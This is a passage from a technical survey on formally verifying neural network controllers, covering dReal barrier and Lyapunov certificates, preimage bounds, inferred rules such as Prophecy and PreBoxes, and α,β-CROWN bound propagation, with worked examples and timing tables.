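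Practical solvers avoid checking most of the grid. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) introduced *dReal*, an open-source solver that handles polynomials, trigonometric functions and exponentials. Like iSAT3, the solver used for the cart-pole, it narrows boxes of possible values and splits them when narrowing stalls. If every box becomes empty, the formula is unsatisfiable. If a nonempty box shrinks below a set width, the solver returns "satisfiable". Gao and colleagues proved that such a search is correct to within η if narrowing never discards a true solution and never keeps a box that interval arithmetic can rule out, and if the final boxes are small enough that g varies by less than η across each one.

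When the solver returns "satisfiable", the user can try again with a smaller η. Gao and colleagues argue that a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe. This argument is convincing when the formula describes the system's own runs, but weaker for a barrier certificate, because the failure may lie in the choice of B. The example loop moves firmly towards −0.5 regardless of the solver's precision.

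An "unsatisfiable" answer is exact only if the solver's code is correct. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) addressed this by having the solver write out a logical proof for a separate program to check. The paper applied the method to inequalities from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres.

### A path-following car

Tuncali and colleagues used dReal to prove that a car stays near a straight path. The car moves at constant speed V, and its state consists of its distance d from the path and the angle θ between its heading and the path. The distance changes at the rate V sin θ and the angle at the rate −c, where c is the steering command. A network with one hidden layer of tanh units computes c from d and θ. The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ within about 11 degrees of zero. It is unsafe if d goes above 5 or below −5,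 or if θ reaches almost 90 degrees.

They found a certificate in four steps.

1. Simulate the loop from random states.
2. Use a linear program to fit a quadratic function W that is positive and falls along the simulated runs.
3. Ask dReal for a state between the starting and unsafe regions where W isn't falling. If it returns one, simulate from there, add the new data and go back to step 2.
4. Choose a level ℓ so that the ellipse W(x) ≤ ℓ contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and confirm both facts with dReal. The certificate is B = W − ℓ.

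Step 3 checks more states than the third condition requires, so the user can choose ℓ afterwards. It leaves out the starting region because d and θ settle there once the car is following the path, and W can't fall at a state where neither changes. Errors in the simulations can't invalidate the proof, which relies only on dReal's answers. A false counterexample causes at most some extra work.

The table shows averages over 30 runs for six of the twelve network sizes.

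| Hidden neurons | Candidates tried | Time per dReal query in step 3 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 1.7 | 380 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50 s | 153 s |

A thousand neurons was far more than the 20 that Pulina and Tacchella's solvers had handled with smooth activations. But the 300-neuron network took almost five times as long as the 1,000-neuron one, which Tuncali and colleagues attribute to dReal's search heuristics. All the networks had just two inputs and one hidden layer, so the times don't show how the method scales with more state variables. The proof also assumes that the network updates the steering continuously, whereas a digital controller updates it at intervals.

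### Margins in training and checking

A network trained to satisfy the three conditions at sample states may violate them slightly between samples. Even if the conditions hold everywhere, the solver may be too imprecise to confirm one that barely holds. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) dealt with both problems by training for stricter conditions than the proof needs.

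They trained two networks together, a controller with 5 ReLU neurons and a barrier function B with 10 smoothed-ReLU neurons. For each sampled starting state, the training loss includes ReLU(B(x) + m), which is zero only if B(x) ≤ −m. Similar terms are zero only if B(x) ≥ m at unsafe states and B falls at a rate of at least m near its zero level. Each condition has its own margin m. "Near" means |B(x)| is below a small constant, since samples almost never land exactly on the zero level.

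On a car problem much like Tuncali's, they first set all three margins to zero. Training succeeded, but the proof failed. After they raised the margin on the third condition to 0.01 and retrained, iSAT3 proved all three conditions. Larger margins make the proof easier but slow training, so they start at zero and increase the margins only when a proof fails.

| System | State variables | Margin on the third condition | Average training time | Proof time |
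|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following car | 2 | 0.01 | 26 s | 8 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.02 | 219 s | 15 s |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 0 | 219 s | 5 s |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0.35 | 766 s | 1,345 s |
| Academic example | 3 | 0.15 | 891 s | 6,071 s |

The networks were the same size in every case, yet the two systems with three state variables took far longer to prove.

A larger margin on the third condition doesn't always help. The rate ∇B·f is the product of the lengths of ∇B and f and the cosine of the angle between them. If the state moves fast, the rate can be very negative even when the angle is just over 90 degrees. A small error in the solver's estimate of ∇B can then bring the angle below 90 degrees and make the rate positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a term that puts a margin on the cosine, and used it for both systems with three state variables.

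Users can also put a margin in the solver's query. Tuncali and colleagues asked dReal for states where W changes at a rate of at least −10⁻⁶, rather than at least 0, which makes the property slightly harder to prove. To be sure of a proof, a candidate's rate must stay below zero by more than the sum of the query margin and η.

A controller can meet these margins and still drive poorly. Zhao and colleagues' first certified car stayed within the safe limits but settled far from the path. They improved its path tracking by widening the safety margin and adding loss terms for stability, but checked the improvement only in simulation.

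### The ball around the equilibrium

A Lyapunov function V can prove that a loop settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and falling along every run that hasn't reached the target. The loop is at rest at the target, so V's rate of change there is 0. At points close enough to the target, both V and its rate of change are within η of 0, so no positive η is small enough to guarantee a proof for the whole region.

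*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains a network as the Lyapunov function V and uses dReal to find counterexamples. It leaves a small ball around the target out of the check, on the grounds that disturbances this small are physically insignificant and that the exclusion doesn't affect what the solver proves outside the ball. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) requires V to fall faster than a constant times the squared distance from the target. This margin shrinks to zero at the target, so the method still has to exclude a small region.

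The two-unit loop shows how the ball's radius r depends on η. The function V(x) = (x + 0.5)² falls at the rate 2(x + 0.5)² near the target. The solver relaxes both the limit on the distance from the target and the conditions on V, so it is certain to confirm the conditions on V only if (r − η)² > η. For η = 0.001, the radius must be more than about 0.033. Making η one hundred times smaller reduces this minimum only about tenfold, to 0.0032.

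Inside the ball, the proof doesn't establish that V is positive or falling. The loop might settle at a state other than the target, as Karg and Lucia's imitation networks tended to do before they corrected the last layer. It might circle the target forever, or leave the ball and come back. But in continuous time it can't leave a certified region V ≤ ℓ that contains the whole ball, because V falls everywhere on that region's boundary. If the region contains no unsafe state, the unproved conditions inside the ball don't affect safety, but convergence to the exact target needs a separate argument.

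With a discrete-time controller, the state can jump out of the excluded ball in one step. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) bounds the jump using a limit on how much the outputs of the plant and controller can change for a given change in their inputs. It proves that runs starting in a suitable invariant set get as close to the target as the user likes, provided the ball is small enough.

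These proofs took a lot of computation. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) reports that a similar method needed three days on a powerful machine, and puts quadrotor control at the limit of what is practical. The survey also suggests that the solver step may not reduce failures in real systems, because models always differ from reality. This is possible, but without the solver step, errors in the certificate could cause failures as well as errors in the model. dReal is still used for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a dReal proof of the Lyapunov conditions for a network that holds an iron ball at a set height.

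### Larger barrier networks in 2025

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the solver with linear bounds computed layer by layer to verify control barrier functions. A proof establishes only that each state in the certified set has some allowed command that keeps the system safe, without fixing a controller. The paper reverses the sign convention, so B is at least 0 on the certified set. Some allowed command must keep B from falling faster than the rate B(x), which means B can fall quickly only while it is large.

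The method divides the region into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. On each piece it computes linear upper and lower bounds on B, its gradient and the plant's equations. If these bounds prove that the condition holds, the piece is finished. If they prove a violation, B isn't a valid barrier function. Otherwise the method splits the piece along its longest edge and tries again. The method doesn't require choosing η, but pieces where B or the condition is close to zero need the most splitting.

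Each row of the table is a different system, and all the barrier networks use tanh units.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Pieces examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

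The new method was more than 300 times faster on the two systems that dReal could finish. Part of the gain may come from running many pieces at once on a graphics card. The last two systems include a choice of command. Networks with two layers of 64 neurons took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes, so the system being controlled mattered at least as much as the network's size.

A trained barrier network may also satisfy the conditions on only part of the region. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) presents a method that searches for such a part, for discrete-time loops and barrier networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The method first uses the network verifier CROWN to find a set of states where the barrier condition holds from one step to the next. Then, starting from a state where B < 0, it moves through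 neighbouring linear pieces of the network to trace the connected region where B ≤ 0. The method accepts this region only if it lies entirely inside the first set.

Discrete time requires one more check. Suppose B ≤ 0 on [−1, 1] and on [3, 4], but only the first interval is safe. A continuous run would have to cross the gap between them, where B is positive, but a discrete step could go from 0.9 to 3.5. Vaisi and colleagues rule this out by checking that B is positive at every state outside the traced region that the loop could reach in one step.

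Certifying an invariant region took about 9.5 seconds for an inverted pendulum with a 20-neuron barrier network, and about 18 seconds for a bicycle with three state variables and a 10-neuron barrier network. In both cases the plant was a network trained on 2,000 samples, so the proofs apply to that learned model. The time to trace a region grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power of the number of state variables. Doubling the neurons quadruples the time with two state variables, and would multiply it by 64 with six.

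## 2019 to 2025: inferring the statement and the region as well as the bound

In the methods described so far, an engineer chose the operating region and the form of the statement, and a tool computed or checked the bound. But engineers don't always know which region to choose. A useful bound is often false over a large region, and a single counterexample gives little idea of where it does hold. From 2019, several groups worked on inferring the region (the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract), and sometimes the statement as well, from the network.

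Many of these methods run the network on sample inputs, find a candidate statement that holds for all of them, and pass it to a verifier. Until the verifier proves the statement, it is no better than a passed test, because it may be false for inputs between the samples.

### Rules built from active neurons

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for rules of the form

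for all x, if x satisfies σ, then F(x) satisfies P.

Here P is a property of the output, such as F(x) ≥ 0.9, and σ is a pattern that requires some units to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. If σ constrains a unit only when it also constrains every unit feeding into it, the inputs that satisfy σ form a polyhedron. A pattern on a single later layer covers a union of such polyhedra. It usually applies to more inputs but is harder to describe in terms of the plant's state.

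One way to find a rule is to start from a single input. In the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x), both units are on at x = 0.5, and F(x) = 1 wherever both are on, so requiring both to be on guarantees F(x) ≥ 0.9. The method then drops the condition on one unit at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the rule still holds. The condition on ReLU(x+1) can be dropped because that unit is on whenever ReLU(x) is. Dropping the condition on ReLU(x) too would allow x = −1, where the output is 0. The final rule is "if ReLU(x) is on, then F(x) ≥ 0.9", which covers every x above 0. The property also holds from −0.1 to 0, but no rule of this kind can include those inputs without including x = −0.9, which has the same pattern and an output of 0.1.

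This method needs many verifier calls, so Gopinath and colleagues also used a data-based method that takes less computation. They ran the network on a large set of inputs and recorded which units in a layer were on and whether P held. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about individual units, to predict whether P holds. Each path through the tree that ends in "P holds" is a candidate rule. They discarded any rule that the data contradicted, ranked the others by how many inputs each covered, and checked them with Reluplex. When a check failed, they constrained more units and tried again.

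The check matters even for the two-unit network. Suppose the only sample between −1 and 0 is x = −0.05, where the output is 0.95. Then every input in the data with ReLU(x+1) on and ReLU(x) off satisfies F(x) ≥ 0.9. The tree can turn this into a rule, but the rule is false at x = −0.5.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using 384,221 inputs. One rule for the advisory "clear of conflict" covered about 109,000 of them, and Reluplex proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. They also extracted 3,600 narrower rules, each describing a polyhedron of inputs, and proved each in about a minute. Together these rules covered only 5,532 of the inputs, about 1.5 per rule, and proving them took up to 60 hours of solver time.

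To make the rules readable, they fitted a box inside each polyhedron. In one box, the intruder is 37,087 to 60,760 feet away, and four more limits cover the angles and speeds. But 16 of the 20 boxes they list fix the intruder's heading at a single value, and the other four let it vary by only 0.01 radians. The boxes are this thin because the method keeps each one within the range of the data it came from. A proof over such a box is valid, but a real aircraft would almost never be inside it.

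The rules were more useful as steps in proofs about regions an engineer had already chosen. To prove that every input in a region A gives the output B, one can prove that every input in A produces a pattern σ in a late layer, and that σ implies B. This cut the time for one ACAS Xu proof from 31 minutes to 7. A direct attempt on a larger region had timed out after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues used the rules to divide that region and checked the parts in parallel, and the longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

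### What Prophecy proves

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned this method into an automated tool. Its rules can compare a unit's value with any threshold, and the network verifier Marabou checks them. For a classifier, Prophecy takes the rule for a given label that covers the most training inputs. It limits the search to the smallest box around those inputs, with similar limits on the values in the rule's layer, and uses Marabou to check whether any other label can score higher there.

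If Marabou finds such a case or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the layer's values to those of one training input. If that also fails, it narrows the input to that single point, where the proof must succeed because the network's output is already known. A "proved" rule may therefore cover a wide region or just one input, so the number of proved rules would mean little without the size of their regions.

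*Prophecy* does not report what share of its rules were proved, but it describes two attempts on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, at the widest setting. For the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three, taking 20 minutes in all. Both rules had been right for every training image they covered. On new images, the rule for 5 was still always right, but about 5% of the images covered by the rule for 2 were not correctly classified as a 2.

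The example closest to a controller is a network that predicts the noise of an airfoil from five measurements, with an average error of 0.192. Prophecy learned a rule for inputs where the error is below 0.192. No verifier can check the error across a whole region, because the true noise level is known only where someone measured it, so Gopinath and colleagues replaced this property with one about the output alone. They took the lowest and highest training outputs among inputs that satisfy the rule, widened this range by 0.192 at each end, and asked whether the network's output always stays within it. This is an output invariant whose region and bound both come from data. They show how to set up the query but report no result, so the bound remains unproved.

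### From a required output back to the inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them. For the two-unit network on [−1, 1], the preimage of "at least 0.6" is the interval [−0.4, 1]. Computing preimages exactly is intractable for large networks. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem such as 3-SAT. Practical methods approximate the preimage from outside or inside, and the two approaches give very different guarantees.

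| Approximation of [−0.4, 1] | Example | What is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | [−0.5, 1] | Every state outside it gives an output below 0.6 |
| Under-approximation | [−0.25, 1] | Every state inside it gives an output of at least 0.6 |

The bound is guaranteed to hold only on the under-approximation. The over-approximation includes x = −0.45, where the output is 0.55, below the bound of 0.6. Over-approximations are still useful for outputs that the engineer wants to avoid. If the engineer over-approximates the set of states with outputs below 0.6 and removes that set from the region, the bound holds for every remaining state.

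Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which computes over-approximations. It encloses the preimage with flat cuts of the form c·x ≥ m, where c is a chosen direction. A cut is valid if m is no greater than the smallest value of c·x over the preimage. To find m, write the output requirement as g(x) ≤ 0 and choose a number γ ≥ 0. Since γg(x) is zero or negative everywhere in the preimage, a valid choice is

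m = the minimum of c·x + γg(x) over the whole region P.

This minimum no longer has a constraint on the output, so methods for ordinary output bounds apply. In the example, g(x) = 0.6 − F(x), and the goal is the preimage's left end, so c = 1. With γ = 0, the minimum is −1, which excludes nothing. With γ = 1, the expression equals −0.4 for every x from −1 to 0 and rises after that, so m = −0.4, the exact left end. INVPROP searches for a good γ and replaces each undecided ReLU with linear bounds. These bounds usually make the cuts looser on larger networks. INVPROP also uses the output requirement to tighten the limits on hidden units, going back over the layers until the cuts stop improving.

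Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator controlled by a small network. They used it to enclose all the states from which the system would be inside an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds and produced an enclosure 1.46 times the size of the true set. The earlier tool ReBreach-LP took 42.9 seconds, and its enclosure was about 4,021 times the size of the true set, even though it had divided the region into pieces. These ratios are estimated from a million samples, but INVPROP's enclosure is proved, so any state outside it is certain to avoid the obstacle at that step.

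Flat cuts always produce a convex set, so they poorly fit a preimage with hollows or gaps. On a small classifier with such a preimage, the enclosure was 4.39 times as large as the preimage. Dividing the region into four reduced this ratio to 1.14 and raised the time from about 4 to 12 seconds. A MILP on the undivided region took 26 minutes to reach 1.47.

### Boxes where the bound surely holds

*Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents PreBoxes, a tool that searches for boxes in which every input meets the requirement.

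1. Add layers to the network so that it has a single output, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails.
2. Divide the region into small boxes.
3. Run the network at points on the boundary of each box, and discard the box if any output is negative.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes into larger ones, so that there are fewer to verify.
5. Check each merged box with the verifier α,β-CROWN and keep those it proves. Divide the most promising of the others and repeat.

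For the requirement F(x) ≥ 0.6, the result depends on how finely step 2 divides [−1, 1].

| Cell width | Cells | Proved region | Share of the true preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | [0, 1] | 71% |
| 0.25 | 8 | [−0.25, 1] | 89% |
| 0.125 | 16 | [−0.375, 1] | 98% |

The uncovered part always lies in the cell that contains −0.4. Step 3 discards this cell because the output at its left end is too low. Smaller cells leave less uncovered, but a network with several inputs needs many more of them.

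The steps before step 5 produce only guesses. For example, the network with a spike of width 0.001 near x = 0.5 might be required to keep its output below 1.5. The cell from 0.5 to 0.75 passes the test at both ends, although the output inside it reaches 2. A sound verifier can't prove that the output stays below 1.5 throughout this cell, so PreBoxes won't report it.

Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on a cart-pole controller with 128 neurons that pushes the cart either left or right. They looked for states where the controller is certain to push in a given direction, and compared PreBoxes with PreimageAppro, which fills the preimage with polyhedra. They estimated the shares from samples.

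| Region | Required command | PreBoxes | PreimageAppro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Left | 80.5% in 21 s | nothing in 2,131 s |
| Large | Right | 78.2% in 16 s | nothing in 2,692 s |
| Small | Left | 60.2% in 81 s | 75.2% in 81 s |
| Small | Right | 33.5% in 20 s | 75.4% in 20 s |

The large region has about 400,000 times the volume of the small one, mainly because it allows speeds of up to 100 in either direction. A cart that is balancing its pole stays near the middle, so the results for the small region are more relevant to a working controller. PreBoxes covered less than the competing method in the small region.

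On the ACAS Xu networks, PreBoxes let all five inputs vary over their full ranges, with a limit of one hour per problem. Its boxes covered between 0.8% and 46.9% of the true preimage in eight problems. The guarantee holds inside the boxes even when this share is low, but most of the acceptable inputs then have no guarantee.

Marzari and colleagues gave up proof to handle larger problems. Their method, RF-ProVe, uses many randomised decision trees to propose regions, then refines them with more samples. It guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that few inputs in a region violate the requirement. The exceptions could include states that the controller often visits, so the guarantee isn't an output invariant.

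### Bounds relative to a trusted controller

Engineers often train a network to replace a conventional controller that they already trust. They can then ask for a bound on the difference between the two, instead of fixed limits on the command. If N is the network and R is the reference controller, the statement to prove is

for all x in P, |N(x) − R(x)| ≤ ε.

The reference supplies a different limit for each state, and the user only has to choose ε.

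Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, developed this approach for robot software. In the case study, a network replaces the conventional controller of a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that balances itself. The original controller computes the command Pe + Dd, where e is the error in the tilt angle, d measures how fast it is changing, and P and D are fixed numbers. Attala requires the network to read the same inputs in the same order and to return outputs within ε of the original's. Attala uses the proof assistant Isabelle to reason about how the software's components exchange messages, and Marabou to check the numerical conditions.

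For Marabou, Attala divides the range of each input into c + 1 intervals, which gives (c + 1)² cells. Each check compares the network's output anywhere in a cell with the reference's values at the cell's corners. If P and D are positive, the reference is lowest at one corner and highest at the opposite one, and a successful check proves that

R(lowest corner) − ε < N(x) < R(highest corner) + ε.

These checks are weaker than the original condition, although Attala treats them as equivalent. R(x) can differ from its corner values elsewhere in the cell, so the proved gap is ε plus the amount R changes across the cell.

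For example, suppose the reference for the two-unit network is the line R(x) = 0.5x + 0.75, which differs from F(x) by at most 0.25 on [−1, 1]. The line rises by 0.5h over a cell of width h, or 0.04 over each of 25 cells of width 0.08. With these cells, the checks succeed for ε = 0.26 and prove a gap of at most 0.26 + 0.04 = 0.3.

Whether 0.3 is small enough depends on the plant. For the earlier loop with next state x + 0.5 − c, a gap of 0.25 from this line was only just small enough to prove that the state stays in [−1, 1], so 0.3 is too large. Using more cells brings the proved gap closer to 0.25 but never reaches it. Because this reference is linear, a MILP solver could bound N(x) − R(x) directly over the whole region, and in exact arithmetic it would find 0.25. The same method would work for Attala's reference, which is also linear.

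A proved gap lets the engineer reuse results about the original controller, with a tolerance. For example, Attala proved that when D is zero, the original software sets the motor speeds to P times the angle, so the version with the network sets them to within ε of that value. Gaps add up, however, so a second network that stays within ε of the first may be up to 2ε from the original controller. The method also requires a controller with no memory from one cycle to the next, and any fault in the original controller carries over to the network.

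### Regions for camera images

A neural network controller that steers from a camera takes an image with thousands of pixel values as input. A box that limits each pixel separately is a poor description of what the camera might see. If the box is large enough to contain the same road shifted slightly to one side, it also contains a vast number of meaningless images, and a bound that must hold for all of them may be useless.

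In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) describe the images with a few learned variables instead. They collect images and steering commands from a driving simulator and train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers z and a decoder network D turns z back into an image. They label each z with the command for its image, and enclose the z values for each kind of command in convex polytopes (bounded polyhedra).

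They then join the decoder to the controller F and use α,β-CROWN to check statements such as

for all z in the left-turn polytope, F(D(z)) is a left-turn command.

The input to this combined network is z, which has far fewer dimensions than an image. To cover poor driving conditions, the researchers retrain the autoencoder on images altered in brightness, rotation, position and blur, and build new polytopes.

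The data determine the polytopes, and the verifier proves or disproves the statement about each one. But the statement is about images the decoder produces, and a decoder rarely reproduces a photograph exactly. Parameshwaran and Wang rely on a theorem that verifying the combined network is equivalent to verifying the controller. With a real camera, applying the proof to the controller depends on how closely the decoder can reproduce the camera's images. A cyclist unlike anything in the training images might be missing from the decoded image, and the proof would then not cover the controller's response to the cyclist.

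### When the system leaves the region

These guarantees hold only inside the stated region. A gust of wind, a faulty sensor or a plant that differs from its model can take the system out of it. The usual remedy is a runtime monitor, a small program that checks at every step whether the state is still in the region. Liu and colleagues suggest using their boxes as the monitored regions, together with the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, trusted controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. Checking a box with n inputs takes only 2n comparisons.

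The alarm must come early enough for the second controller to act. In the earlier loop with next state x + c, the two-unit network takes the state from 0.5 to 1.5 in one step, so a monitor on the boundary of [−1, 1] raises no alarm until the state is outside. The monitor should instead check whether the network's next step is safe from the current state. Between −1 and 0 the next state is 2x + 1, which stays in [−1, 1], while from any state above 0 it exceeds 1. The monitor should therefore hand over control as soon as x is above 0. A backup that commands 0 would hold this plant where it is, but for most plants the backup needs its own safety proof.

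Such early warning is unnecessary for a forward invariant region as long as the model is right, so an alarm there means that one of the proof's assumptions has failed. The monitor also receives only the measured state, so its boundary must lie inside the proved one by at least the largest measurement error. Another option is to check each command against a control envelope, which specifies the safe commands for every state.

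Prophecy also includes a different kind of monitor, which compares each new input with rules learned from the network's past successes and mistakes. It labels the output correct, incorrect or uncertain according to which rules match more often. These rules are unproved, so a "correct" label is only a prediction. A monitor for a camera-based controller is harder to build, because an encoder assigns some z to every image, however strange. The monitor would have to check that z lies in a proved polytope and also compare the decoded image with the original.

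## 2021 to 2026: bound propagation and branch and bound

PreBoxes, the camera-image method and Song's forward invariance proofs all used the network verifier α,β-CROWN. A MILP solver checks a property of a network by solving one large optimisation problem. α,β-CROWN instead uses bound propagation to compute quick, rough bounds over many small pieces of the region at once, and does more work only where a bound is too loose to show whether the property holds. The tool is named after two refinements, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, which both date from 2021.

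### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input s lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and bound propagation encloses its output between two straight lines:

αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every such slope is valid because αs is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative.

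In the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the first unit is always on, so only ReLU(x) needs the two lines. They are αx and 0.5x + 0.5. Since F subtracts this unit, the upper bound on F uses the lower line, and the lower bound uses the chord:

0.5x + 0.5 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never below 0, the true minimum. The right side is the constant 1, the true maximum, when α = 1, but when α = 0 it is 1 + x, which reaches 2.

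An engineer who wants the output range should therefore choose α = 1. But suppose the network controls a plant whose next state is x + 0.5 − F(x), and the state must stay in [−1, 1]. Substituting the two bounds on F shows that the next state lies between αx − 0.5 and 0.5x.

| α | Upper bound on the command | Largest command it allows | Proved range of next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + x | 2 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
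| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5x | 1.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | [−1.5, 0.5] |

The slope that gives the exact output range fails to prove that the loop stays in the region, while the slope that allows impossible commands, up to 2, gives the exact range of next states without any splitting. The dangerous states for this plant are near −1, where a large command would push the state out of the region. The bound 1 + x is exact there and loose only for positive x, where the state can decrease without leaving the region. The right α depends on the property to be proved about the plant, so a tool that finds the tightest output bound before analyzing the plant can fail where a joint calculation succeeds.

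### Working back from the output

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes how the tool handles deeper networks. The tool starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative weight by its lower line. It then writes the inputs of those ReLUs in terms of the previous layer, and repeats the process until only the state variables remain. The result is a linear function of the state, so the tool can find its largest value over a box directly, by setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower limit.

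The lines depend on l and u for every unit, which the tool can get by applying the same procedure to each unit in turn, as if that unit were the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Unlike interval arithmetic, it accounts for different units depending on the same state.

Other operations have enclosing lines too. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the product (x − a)(y − b) can't be negative, so xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. Tangents and chords enclose sines and tanh units. The tool can therefore bound any formula built from such operations, and the user can write the controller, the plant and a barrier function as a single program. The tool checks how fast a barrier function changes along a run by adding the chain rule for its gradient to the program and bounding the result.

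The input region must be a box. For any other region, the user checks an "or" statement over a surrounding box. For example, to prove that a cruise controller never accelerates when the gap is short, one would check that either the command is at most 0 or the gap is long enough. The interface accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, so a user cannot prove a limit that the output exactly reaches. The two-unit network's output reaches 1, so F(x) < 1 is false, and a user would have to check a slightly looser limit such as F(x) < 1.001.

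### Optimising the slopes and splitting cases

α-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient descent. In the example, the largest command allowed is 2 − α, so lowering that bound moves α up to 1. The smallest next state is −0.5 − α, so raising that bound moves α down to 0. A real network has a separate α for each undecided unit, and the tool adjusts them together. It can stop at any point, because every choice between 0 and 1 gives a true bound.

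If the best slopes still leave the bound too loose, the tool splits the problem, for instance by cutting the box of states in two. Cutting [−1, 1] at 0 fixes the unit ReLU(x) as inactive on one half and active on the other, so the linear bounds become exact and two cells are enough to answer any question about the example. With plain intervals for the command, the same loop needed at least four cells.

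The other way is to split an undecided unit into an "on" case and an "off" case. This alone may not help, as *Closing the Loop* points out, because the linear bound doesn't use the condition that defines the case. When ReLU(x) is off, F(x) = x + 1. The largest value of x + 1 over [−1, 1] is 2, although x can't be positive in this case. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the missing condition. For x ≤ 0 and any β ≥ 0, the term −βx is zero or positive, so

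F(x) ≤ 1 + x − βx.

With β = 1 the bound is 1, which is exact. The tool optimises the β values along with the slopes. INVPROP uses γ in the same way to include an output requirement when bounding the inputs.

When the tool cuts boxes, a splitting rule determines which variable to cut. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then cuts the side with the largest product. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car's starting position varies by 20 and the following car's speed by 0.2. If the coefficients were 0.001 for the position and 1 for the speed, the products would be 0.02 and 0.2, so this rule would cut the speed first. The longest-side rule would cut the position many times before cutting the speed. Li and colleagues note that their preferred rule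 doesn't always do better.

A full run has three stages.

1. Search for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, and stop if one turns up.
2. Compute one bound for the whole box, and stop if it proves the property.
3. Split the box repeatedly, bound the pieces in parallel and discard those that pass, while searching the rest for counterexamples.

A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, which is the main practical difference from a MILP solver. The run ends when no pieces remain, a counterexample is found, or time runs out.

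### Time limits, tolerances and training

By default, the tool refines a bound for up to 360 seconds. Stopping earlier gives a looser bound that is still valid. One of the tutorial's examples limits refinement to 30 seconds and 100 rounds of splitting. A limit of one round returns the plain bound, with no splitting.

Sherlock lets the user set the slack δ and runs for as long as it needs, whereas α,β-CROWN takes a time limit and doesn't set the slack in advance. In its optimisation mode, α,β-CROWN also returns the most extreme value it found at an actual state, so the user can work out the maximum slack. If it proves that a command stays below 1.3 and finds a state where the command is 1, the slack is at most 0.3.

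A tolerance in the property itself needs more care. The tutorial's example of a Lyapunov function V, which should fall at every step, asks the tool to prove that

V(next state) < 0.9·V(state) + 10⁻⁶.

The small term avoids trouble at the target, where V can't fall. But the inequality guarantees a fall only where V is at least 10⁻⁵, and below that level V may rise slightly. This tolerance weakens the claim being proved, whereas a coarse solver precision η in dReal can stop dReal from proving a true claim. α,β-CROWN can also run scripts written for dReal after a one-line change, so users can compare the two tools on the same formula.

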